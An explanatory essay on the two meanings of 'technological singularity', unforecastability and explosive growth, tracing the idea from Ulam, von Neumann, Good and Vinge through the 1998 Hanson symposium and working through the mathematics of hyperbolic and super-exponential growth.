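# Two Meanings of "Singularity": An Unpredictable Future and Explosive Growth

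## The two claims and where the word came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology, in most versions artificial intelligence, changes human life so deeply that history no longer follows its familiar course. Writers have used the term since the 1980s for at least two claims. The unforecastability claim is that people today cannot usefully predict what will happen beyond some future point. The explosive-growth claim is that the percentage growth rate of output, technology or AI capability will keep rising, to far above any past rate.

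Someone who expects growth to speed up until world output doubles within a single year is making the explosive-growth claim. At 3 percent a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, doubling takes about 23 years, so this is an extreme forecast, but a definite one that statisticians could check. Someone who adds that no one can say what the world will then be like is making the unforecastability claim, which doesn't depend on fast growth. The century after a nuclear war might be just as hard to foresee, even if output shrank throughout.

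### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest use that later writers cite is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be bringing humanity towards an "essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

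The first part of this recollection is about speed. The last part is about a break, and it is vaguer than it looks, because a change in the kind of life humans lead could still be foreseeable. Ulam also doesn't say whether the word "singularity" was his own or his friend's.

Von Neumann's own published views are easier to establish. In *Can we survive technology?*, an article for Fortune, von Neumann (1955) wrote that "technological evolution is still accelerating". He argued that the industrial revolution had stayed tolerably safe because each gain in speed could spread over a larger territory, and that the earth was now running out of territory. He wrote that "nobody can say" how the resulting crisis would end, but his reason for that doubt had little to do with acceleration. In a passage that the Institute for Advanced Study reprints in *Of Historical Note*, he argued from experience that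 even smaller technological changes had transformed politics and society in ways that were "not a priori predictable", and that most first guesses had been wrong. That argument would apply to slow change as well. So in 1955 von Neumann held a version of each claim, on separate grounds.

The next text usually cited in this history is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, with human intelligence "left far behind". The term now means a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the making of more capable AI systems. James Barrat points out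 in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good never used the word "singularity".

Good's argument also did not depend on an unknowable future. He thought someone would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen, and he expected it to be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In his brief argument, each machine designs a better successor, but he does not specify how much better or how long each round takes, so the argument implies no particular rate of growth.

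Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word to superhuman intelligence. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in the magazine Omni in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reproduces the passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "an intellectual transition as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" at a black hole's centre, and the world would pass "far beyond our understanding".

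His evidence came from his own work as a writer. He complained that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. Apart from the word "soon", the passage is entirely about whether the future can be understood, and it contains no growth rate or curve.

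Ten years later both claims appear together. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) first argued that progress will be "much more rapid" once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that it may well include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Developments that people had put a million years away would probably arrive in the next century. He called this "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Soon after, he turned to the limits of prediction, describing the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version published in Whole Earth Review that winter, kept both sets of phrases.

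Vinge's essay links the two claims through superhuman intelligence. He quoted Good on the explosion and Ulam on the conversation, and remarked that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", though Ulam's sentence doesn't establish that. He then distinguished his own idea from theirs. Von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". A mind greater than ours would invent faster than we do, and for the same reason we could not follow what it was doing (a separate section covers the reasoning for this second step). If superhuman minds cause both effects, it is natural to use one name for both, though this makes it easy to forget over time that they are different.

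The emphasis moved from understanding to pace within six years of the 1983 *Omni* passage. The Historical Dictionary's next quotation is from a 1989 story in *Analog*, in which a character credits the idea to Vinge and explains it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort of keeping up will overwhelm people. By 2010, Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings in circulation in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, with "prediction horizon" and "infinite progress" as separate entries, and noted that Vinge's essay alone used several of them.

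### The two borrowed images

Some of the confusion comes with the word itself, which already had two homes.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined, becomes infinite or otherwise stops behaving well. The standard example is 1/x, which has no value at x = 0 and grows without bound as x approaches 0 from above. The explosive-growth claim draws on this image, with output rising ever more steeply as time approaches a fixed date.

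The word's other source is the physics of black holes. In the simplest solutions of general relativity, a black hole has a singularity at its centre, where the curvature of space-time becomes infinite. Around it lies the event horizon, a boundary that nothing, including light, can cross outwards, so an outside observer cannot see what happens inside. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon. The unforecastability claim is similarly about what people can know from where they stand now, and it leaves open how life will look to those who live later.

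Strictly, then, the image for an unpredictable future should be the event horizon, not the singularity. Vinge's 1983 sentence conflated the two by using the centre of the black hole, where the infinity is, to stand for something impenetrable. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* similarly moves from a graph that veers off towards infinity to a technology that accelerates into "unpredictable regions".

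Replying in 1998 to commentators whom the economist Robin Hanson had brought together, Vinge wrote that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he meant to convey by "singularity", and that he had borrowed the word from general relativity. He did not claim that anything becomes infinite, and he conceded that the label's "greatest weakness" was probably that it implies something does. Vinge (2005) gave both analogies again, more carefully, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. He took from mathematics a place where "some regularity property is lost", and from physics a place beyond which things are "intrinsically less knowable".

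He is right that a mathematical singularity need not involve infinity. The absolute-value function, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers, has a singularity at 0 because its graph has a corner there, but its value stays finite. Ulam's phrase may be even further from the idea of a curve rising to infinity. In the theory of complex functions, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no value, not even infinity, and takes almost every possible value in any neighbourhood, however small. Ulam and von Neumann were mathematicians and would have known this, but nothing in Ulam's sentence shows whether they meant it. He may have used "essential" in its ordinary sense.

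### Kinds of growth

The explosive-growth claim depends on the difference between exponential growth, in the exact sense of the term, and something faster. People often use "exponential" loosely to mean "very fast".

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. A firm that starts with 100 machines and adds 10 a year is growing linearly, and its percentage growth rate falls from 10 percent in the first year to 5 percent once it has 200 machines. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time, which is about ten years at 7 percent a year. Any stretch of an exponential curve, suitably rescaled, looks like any other, so no date on the curve is special. The point where it seems to "take off" depends on how the axes are scaled.

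In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising without limit, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, where doubling times shorten so fast that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, called the blow-up date (t*). The table gives successive doubling times, in years, for four quantities whose first doubling takes ten years.

| Growth | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time for all later doublings to finish |
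|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | They never finish |
| Exponential | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | They never finish |
| Super-exponential, without a blow-up date | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | They never finish |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | They finish by year 20 |

The last two rows are identical for the first two doublings. In the third row, the tenth doubling takes one year and the hundredth about five weeks, but the total time still grows without limit as doublings are added, so the quantity is finite at every date. In the fourth row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on never exceeds 20 years. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, are complete about a week before the end of year 20, and infinitely many more would have to fit into that week. No real quantity can do this, so a hyperbolic model must stop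 describing reality by the blow-up date at the latest. The section on growth to infinity at a finite date covers which equation produces such a curve.

Taken literally, Vinge's phrase "exponential runaway" describes the steady growth in the table's second row. His argument about ever shorter time scales fits the third or fourth row, but he never said which.

### Forecasts and how far they reach

A forecast is a statement about a particular quantity or event at a particular future time, specific enough to check later. For example, "World output in 2040 will be twice this year's level" is a forecast, but "Everything will be different" is too vague to check.

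A probability forecast gives each possible outcome a chance, such as 70 percent that output will have doubled by a given date and 30 percent that it will not. One result cannot show whether such a forecast was right, but many results can show whether a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. This matters for the unforecastability claim because being uncertain is different from being unable to forecast. Someone who gives the right odds on a range of outcomes has useful knowledge, even without knowing which will occur.

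The prediction horizon is how far ahead forecasts of a given quantity still beat an uninformed guess, such as the long-run average. For the weather on a given day it is roughly two weeks, after which a meteorologist does no better than the seasonal average. But meteorologists can predict with great confidence that July in Paris will be warmer than January, and astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead. Because each quantity has its own horizon, the claim that "the future is unpredictable" is incomplete until the speaker says which part of the future they mean.

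Von Neumann's own predictions are a small example. He followed history closely, and Ulam said that most of his guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War and the military events during it were "amazingly correct". After the war, he thought a new calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, but it did not come.

### Weak and strong versions

Both claims come in degrees. In a weak version of the explosive-growth claim, the growth rate rises far above any in the historical record and then levels off. It might reach 30 percent a year, for instance, which would double output in under three years. In a strong version, output follows a hyperbolic curve until physical limits stop it, shortly before the date when the curve would reach infinity. Almost no one defends the literal version, in which progress becomes infinite, so the objection that infinite output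 is impossible applies to very few people's views. Sandberg includes this version in his list but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible.

The weak unforecastability claim is that forecasts about the world after superhuman intelligence will be less reliable and shorter-range than past forecasts. The strong claim is that no forecast of anything important beyond that point beats an uninformed guess. Vinge stated both at different times. In a 1995 interview with Wired, preserved in Elon University's database of predictions, he said the singularity was so named because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later, after several of Hanson's commentators had objected to this claim, he fell back on a "mild form", in which progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality and less knowable than before. He still thought that form very credible. He admitted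 that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had no decisive argument for it and increasingly saw Hanson's view as plausible that people could understand greater minds at least in a general way.

Vinge's own practice was closer to the mild form from the beginning, because he did make predictions about the world after the singularity. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that it would have "extremely high-bandwidth networking" and would still have plenty of uses for automation of about human intelligence.

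## Why minds greater than ours might be unpredictable

Vinge ran into this problem as an author before he had a name for it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website largely about AI, reproduces his account. He wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence but never did. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can describe a genius's prizes and other people's awe, but the plot also needs the genius to do things, and the author has to think of them first.

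### The argument in steps

Applied to the real future, the same difficulty gives an argument with four premises:

1. To forecast the future, one has to forecast what the minds that shape it will do.
2. To forecast what a mind will do, one needs a model of it that yields its choices.
3. Anyone whose model yielded the choices of a smarter mind could make those choices too, and so would be as smart as that mind.
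4. Minds smarter than ours will come to shape events.

If all four are true, human beings cannot forecast the future once such minds are at work.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that predicting a mind's decisions takes equal intelligence. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

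The proof does not establish the strong claim that we cannot forecast such a mind's actions better than chance. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals, and he adds that better-than-random statistical forecasts remain possible. We may also be able to predict some specific actions. A weak chess player can predict a champion's next move when there is only one sensible way to recapture a piece.

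Someone can also predict a mind's decisions without being as smart as that mind. A poor chess player who owns two copies of a chess program can often find out what the first will play by running the second on the same position. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by saying that the programmers of a superhuman chess program give up their ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". That qualification seems right, but the exception is of little use to people today, who would have to forecast the choices of machines that nobody has built yet.

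### Popper's argument from future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had reached a similar conclusion without assuming superhuman minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against historicism, his term for the view that history follows laws that a science of society could use to predict its course. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on a personal blog, quotes his argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of human knowledge influences it and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper concluded that historicism fails.

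Popper's argument depends on the premise that future knowledge cannot be predicted, as Mises Wire, an economics and philosophy magazine, points out. Popper reasoned that a prediction of future knowledge would already contain that knowledge, so it would no longer be future knowledge. As he put it, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would have made the discovery then.

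This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but much less so about whether and when the discovery will come. In 1990 the Human Genome Project set out to read the human genome within fifteen years, and it announced success in 2003. Nobody in 1990 knew the sequence, but the planners had a fair idea of when they would know it. Popper himself allowed that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He ruled out forecasts of history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. The philosopher Richard McDonough likewise concludes that the argument refutes certain forms of historicism, those that claim to be scientific.

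Popper's argument implies that every generation has limited foresight, but it gives no reason to expect prediction to become harder at a particular time. It applied equally in 1800, when people could still make some useful forecasts. A defender of Vinge therefore needs the premises about smarter minds to explain why the future should become unpredictable at one particular point.

### Goldfish and butterflies

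Those premises received their most thorough public scrutiny in 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people, including I. J. Good, Freeman Dyson and Marvin Minsky, to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. An open discussion followed for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology.

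Vinge had likened the relationship between posthumans and people to that between people and goldfish. Hanson thought Vinge had overlooked a threshold. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims and eventually compute a very wide range of results, and far more restricted ones. Human beings are general in this sense. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, so their failure is poor evidence about creatures that have it. Hanson added that groups of people already understand things no member does, and that a few years of serious work had taught physicists a great deal about quantum computers. He thought new kinds of mind might "somewhat thicken the fog", but he still saw a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than a wall.

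This is a good answer to the goldfish comparison. It is a weaker answer to the four-step argument, because understanding how a mind works is different from being able to derive its choices. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew how it chose its moves but could not have chosen them themselves. Understanding that comes only "eventually" is also of limited use to a forecaster. One contributor to a July 1998 email thread, *Re: The Singularity*, agreed with Hanson that people could understand a superintelligence in detail, but thought the understanding might be out of date by the time it came. He compared this to an early processor trying to break the codes of a much later one that changes them daily.

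The same message separates two kinds of ignorance. One is not knowing how things will turn out, as when people in 1798 could not predict 1898 and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. The other, which on this reading is what worried Vinge, is being unable to imagine the possibilities at all. The difference matters for probability forecasts because a forecaster can give odds only on outcomes that someone has thought of, and must group the rest under "something else". If that category takes most of the probability, the odds may be honest but not very useful. Hanson's fog is milder because we could at least name the possible outcomes.

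Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer on the same email list, considered a comparison similar to the goldfish one, in which posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects. Insects probably don't understand anything, he argued, so it is no surprise that they don't understand us. But evolution has given them a working model of their surroundings, and he thought the fair test was whether that model predicts humans as well as it predicts the other things insects deal with. By that test, insects do reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom do try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long lived off humans with great success. Finney concluded that we might draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

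Finney's examples, however, are all survivors. Lice acquired their model over countless generations in which the worse-adapted died, and humans facing a new kind of mind would have no such run of trials. Fleeing from large moving bodies also doesn't protect a butterfly from a farmer who sprays the field or ploughs up the meadow. So his point supports forecasts of some posthuman behaviour, at the level of detail we can manage, but it doesn't assure us that we could forecast the behaviour that decides our fate.

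### What physics and values can settle

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, considered an event predictable as long as we think some possible futures are more likely than others. The outcome of the 1996 American presidential election was not certain beforehand, but forecasters could rightly give Bill Clinton a very high chance of beating Bob Dole. By that standard, Nielsen found it "ridiculous" to say that we can make no useful predictions about a world with dominant AI.

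His main method was to rule futures out. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no machine will ever signal faster than light. In 1982 two groups of researchers found that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. They used only facts known since the 1920s, so there may be many more such limits to find in theories we already have. There are also limits in computer science. For example, mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer, however intelligent its program, can efficiently solve the general problem of working out what an enormous logical circuit outputs from a compact description of it.

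These limits are as reliable as the theories behind them. Yampolskiy quotes an example from chemistry, whose rules are so well established that we can expect no mind, however clever, to turn lead into gold by chemical reactions without radioactive materials. He also quotes a contrasting example from human psychology, which is complicated and only partly known. People have often found surprising ways to exploit it, so we should expect a superior mind to find more. Someone in the tenth century who listed what the twentieth could not do would have got much of it wrong. Even a reliable limit, such as the speed of light, leaves almost everything about a future civilisation open. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and that he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about political and economic institutions.

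The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought some things about a future with superintelligence could be predicted. He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. His boldest suggestion was that one could forecast the outcome from the values of whoever holds power. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what they value. Those minds could then use very advanced technology to arrange the world to suit their values. Bostrom thought that there were fairly few plausible values, and therefore few plausible futures, and that once one value had won, events would tend towards the future that matched it.

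Bostrom's argument doesn't require forecasters to derive a superior mind's choices, because it predicts the outcome directly from what that mind wants. He acknowledged that it may be hard to compute what arrangement of matter best serves a given value, and harder still to imagine what living there would be like. His assumption that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake now looks like the weakest part of the argument. Two decades later, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) still treated "value loading", or getting the intended values into a new agent, as an open problem.

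Some writers also doubted that smarter minds would shape events. Vinge had written in the abstract of his 1993 essay that soon after the creation of superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended". Nielsen replied with the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Very intelligent beings may lack the wish or the means to run other people's lives, and may prefer some niche that humans hardly use. Human affairs outside that niche would then stay as predictable as before. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, expected that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms, and would mostly have to work at their pace.

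Vinge found coexistence plausible. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but he feared that the less capable ones would remain on Earth with us. If More is right, people could forecast the superintelligent world partly from what they know of human institutions, at least while those institutions matter.

### What Vinge kept

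By the end of the exchange, Vinge had reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second claim underlies the "mild form" he called very credible.

The wording is comparative and concerns kinds of progress. It doesn't imply that all knowledge stops, and it is compatible with nearly everything his critics wanted to predict. It is also harder to test than the strong claim, which a single good forecast about the posthuman world would refute. To show that progress had become qualitatively less understandable, we would first need a way to measure understanding.

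Vinge even sketched a superhuman that people might largely understand. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably a small part of the whole. A superhuman might likewise have a conscious self no deeper than ours, which makes decisions using the output of a vastly larger unconscious system. It would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We might understand its motives even where we could not trace how it reached its conclusions.

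In a message to the list, Hanson said he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He found it hard to object much to the new phrase, since most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants in a billion years may be very hard to envision. He still disputed the timing, because Vinge suggested that a change of that size could take place within a few years of the first superhuman AI. The two men therefore ended fairly close on the question of knowledge, and their remaining disagreement about speed belongs to the explosive-growth claim.

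### Predicting results without predicting moves

Neither man had quite explained how someone could know something important about what will happen without knowing what a superior mind will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had also commented in 1998, offered an explanation ten years later in *Belief in Intelligence*. He did not know what moves Kasparov would make in a chess game. His guess would be the best move he could find himself, and he would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. So his belief that Kasparov is the better player must be a prediction about how the game will end, not about Kasparov's moves. He assigns most of the probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

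His everyday example is a friend driving you to the airport in an unfamiliar city. You can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but you can confidently predict where the car will end up. Ordinary forecasts work forward step by step from a starting point, as an astronomer's model of the solar system does. Here you can skip the steps and don't need to know the starting point, as long as you know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city.

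Yudkowsky's companion post *Expected Creative Surprises* describes a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". It also distinguishes this unpredictability from noise. The moves of someone who plays chess at random are also hard to predict, but we can safely predict that the player will lose.

Arbital illustrates this contrast with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move. The spectator can be well calibrated even with no idea which move Deep Blue will choose, for instance by giving each of twenty legal moves 5 percent. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using exactly the spectator's probabilities. In any given position, the spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to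 lose. The spectator therefore knows something about the result that the move probabilities don't contain.

The difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue is clearest when a move surprises the spectator. Let V(x) be Deep Blue's estimate of how good its chances are after playing move x. Leaving ties aside, Deep Blue plays a move z only if V(z) > V(y) for every other legal move y. Suppose the spectator expected x and thought z unlikely. If Deep Blue plays z, the spectator learns that V(z) > V(x). The most likely explanation is that z is stronger than it looked, so the spectator should now expect Deep Blue to do even better than before. If RandomBlue plays z, it has probably drawn a bad move by chance, so the spectator should expect it to lose sooner.

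Arbital calls this state of mind, with less confidence about the actions and more about the result, Vingean uncertainty. It arises because people cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. A spectator who could would see the best move at once, and would be as confident about the moves as about the result. Standard decision theory assumes a reasoner with this ability. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if such an agent knows its future self will act rationally, it already knows which policy that self will follow. The theory therefore has trouble describing an agent that trusts a smarter successor without foreseeing what the successor will do. The models Demski and Garrabrant knew of in 2019 covered only limited cases, such as agents that settle for any result above a set threshold.

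When one player is strong enough relative to another, we can be nearly certain who will win. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games. Its author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero could win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single one. Ignoring draws, AlphaZero would be more likely than not to succeed only if the grandmasters' chance of winning each game were below about 0.7 percent. Nobody has run the experiment, but few chess players would bet on the grandmasters.

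### Where known goals run out

Chess makes this kind of forecast easy because the rules fix what both players want. In the July 1998 email thread, Hanson had offered a paper of his own as a mathematical prediction of some posthuman behaviour. Dan Clemmensen (1998) thought it well reasoned, but objected that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the structure and motives of the superintelligence. The passenger in the car also relies on an assumption about motives. Unless he believes that the driver wants to reach the airport, he can't infer the destination from the driver's skill. If the driver's intentions are unknown, greater skill makes the destination harder to predict, because a better driver can reach more places.

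Knowing a mind's goal is not always enough to predict its actions. In notes on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the Future of Life Institute records that people expected a strong opponent to build up visible territory early. AlphaGo's goal was only to win, and the best way to win turned out not to involve big early leads. Professionals who knew that goal exactly mistook some of AlphaGo's good moves for errors. They could have predicted that it would win, but not how. This hardly matters in a board game, but in the wider world people would care a great deal about how a mind reached its goal, because its methods could affect things the goal leaves out.

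The forecast also depends on unequal strength. When two players of Kasparov's level meet, we can't predict the winner just from knowing that both want to win and play superbly. Several rival superintelligences would pose the same problem, and a forecaster would have to return to Bostrom's suggestion that economic rationality limits what competitors do. There may not be distinct rivals at all. A 1996 essay that Vinge attached to his replies imagines a worldwide system of billions of reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman, whose boundaries and identities keep changing as they merge and divide. In such a system, it would be hard to know whose goals to base a forecast on.

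A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's goals can still make some predictions about it. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. From its metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could infer that it moves things and power around efficiently and that some intelligence designed it, even if they had no idea of its purpose. Almost any purpose needs energy and materials, so an observer may be surer of an agent's methods than of its aims. An observer can also guess a goal from the results of an agent's past actions, and then predict similar results in future. But this requires a record of behaviour, which forecasters don't have before the first superintelligence exists.

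How unpredictable a superior mind is also depends on the setting. Adults know perfect play in noughts and crosses, so a superior mind could not play it better than they do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a strong chess program can make moves a novice would never imagine, but the novice knows it won't upset the board. The program can act only within the game. A mind with general abilities and access to the world would not have this limit, so the novice would have no basis for such confidence.

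A forecaster can sometimes predict totals and averages without following the individual events. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these, the only known way to find out exactly what happens is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler rules could still reproduce the large-scale behaviour of such systems if they ignored the fine detail. The totals and averages of an economy with many separate actors may be predictable in a similar way. They would be less predictable if a single mind made the main decisions, because its choices would not average out.

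The table sets out what the argument from superior minds leaves open to forecasting, with Popper's argument added where it applies.

| Subject of the forecast | Can people still predict it? | What the forecast depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and computational limits | Yes | The underlying theory is right. Even then, the limits leave a very wide range of futures open. |
| Aggregate quantities, such as total output or energy use | In part | Many separate actors, or a firm constraint, determine the total. One dominant mind could move it at will. |
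| Goals | In part | The makers succeed in passing on their values, or past behaviour reveals the goals. Common means, such as gathering energy, are easier to predict than final aims. |
| Results, where the goal is known | Often, and better as the gap in ability grows | No rival is equally strong, and the forecast concerns what the goal names, not its side effects. |
| Particular inventions | Mostly not | Popper's argument rules out knowing the content in advance. People can sometimes forecast that someone will solve a well-defined problem, and roughly when. |
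| Particular actions | Mostly not | Exceptions are forced moves, simple closed games, and cases where the forecaster can run a copy of the system. |

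## How growth can reach infinity at a finite date

Unlike the argument from superior minds, which needs no assumption about growth rates, the strong version of the explosive-growth claim assumes that a quantity's percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. Output might grow this way if richer societies invent more, and AI capability might if better systems do better AI research. A few lines of algebra show that a quantity growing this way can reach infinity at a finite date.

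### The growth equation

Let X be the level of whatever grows, and dX/dt the amount it gains per unit of time. The equation is

dX/dt = kX^(1+ε)

The constant k sets the overall pace, and ε (the Greek letter epsilon) measures how strongly the level of X feeds back into its growth. Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, g = kX^ε. If ε is 0, the growth rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If ε is negative, the growth rate falls as X rises. If ε is positive, the growth rate rises with X. For example, when ε = 0.5, quadrupling X doubles the growth rate. A later section on growth theory covers what might determine ε in a real economy.

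To find the level at each date, put everything that involves X on one side, as X^(−1−ε) dX = k dt, and add up both sides from the start, when X equals X0. The result is

X0^(−ε) − X^(−ε) = εkt

When ε is positive, the left side can never reach X0^(−ε), because X^(−ε) shrinks towards zero as X grows but never gets there. The right side rises steadily for ever. The two sides can therefore agree only up to a certain date, and as that date approaches X has to exceed every finite number. Writing g0 = kX0^ε for the growth rate at the start, and rearranging, gives

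X(t) = X0(1 − t/t*)^(−1/ε), with t* = 1/(εg0)

Here t is the time since the start, and t* is the value of t at the blow-up date. Doubling either the initial growth rate or ε halves t*.

The growth rate at any moment is 1/(ε × time left), so it doubles whenever the time left halves. Each doubling of X multiplies the time left by 2^(−ε), so each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. When ε = 1, that factor is one half, which gives the doubling times of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years in the hyperbolic row of the first section's table.

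### A worked example

Suppose output grows at 3 percent a year now and ε is 0.5. Then t* = 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. The first doubling takes about 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8, with each taking about 71 percent as long as the one before. The table compares this path with steady growth at 3 percent. Growth rates are instantaneous, and levels are multiples of the starting level.

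| Year | Growth rate, ε = 0.5 | Level, ε = 0.5 | Level, steady 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 | 6.0 |
| 66 | 300% | 10,000 | 7.2 |

After twenty years the two economies differ by about 12 percent, which a war or a long recession could easily hide. By year 60 one is more than sixteen times the size of the other. The larger economy then grows a hundredfold in the next six years, and eight months after that the formula for its size gives no value.

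A "doubling time" for such a curve is ambiguous unless its definition is given. At a constant 3 percent, output doubles in 23 years, but the first doubling above takes only 19.5 years because the growth rate rises along the way. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, apply the same equation to AI software, with ε = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, the model blows up after 16.65 months. If it is the actual length of the first doubling, the model blows up after 19 months. They offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

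### Faster than exponential, with no blow-up date

With this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. This follows from raising X to a power, which is a convenient choice but only one of many. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines growth under a general rule, dX/dt = f(X), where f can be any function that stays positive.

His test adds up travel times. Climbing a small step dX at speed f(X) takes a time of dX/f(X), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. The time for the whole climb is

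t* = ∫ dX/f(X), from X0 to infinity

If this integral is finite, the curve reaches infinity at that date. If the integral is infinite, X may still pass every level eventually, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. For f(X) = kX^(1+ε), the integral is 1/(εg0), as before. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, used this test in a footnote about capital and remarked that saying a quantity will eventually exceed any bound is very different from saying it will do so "before Christmas".

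Super-exponential growth requires less than the integral test does. It is enough that the growth rate, f(X)/X, rises without limit. Ord's main example of a rule that meets the weaker condition and fails the stronger one is

dX/dt = X log X

The growth rate here is log X, which has no upper limit. But the integral of 1/(X log X) is log(log X), which also rises without limit, though very slowly, so X is finite at every date. For a starting level above 1, the solution is X(t) = X0^(e^t), whose exponent grows exponentially. Each squaring of X takes the same amount of time. If, with time suitably scaled, X rose from 10 to 100 in ten years, it would reach 10,000 in the next ten and 100 million in the ten after that.

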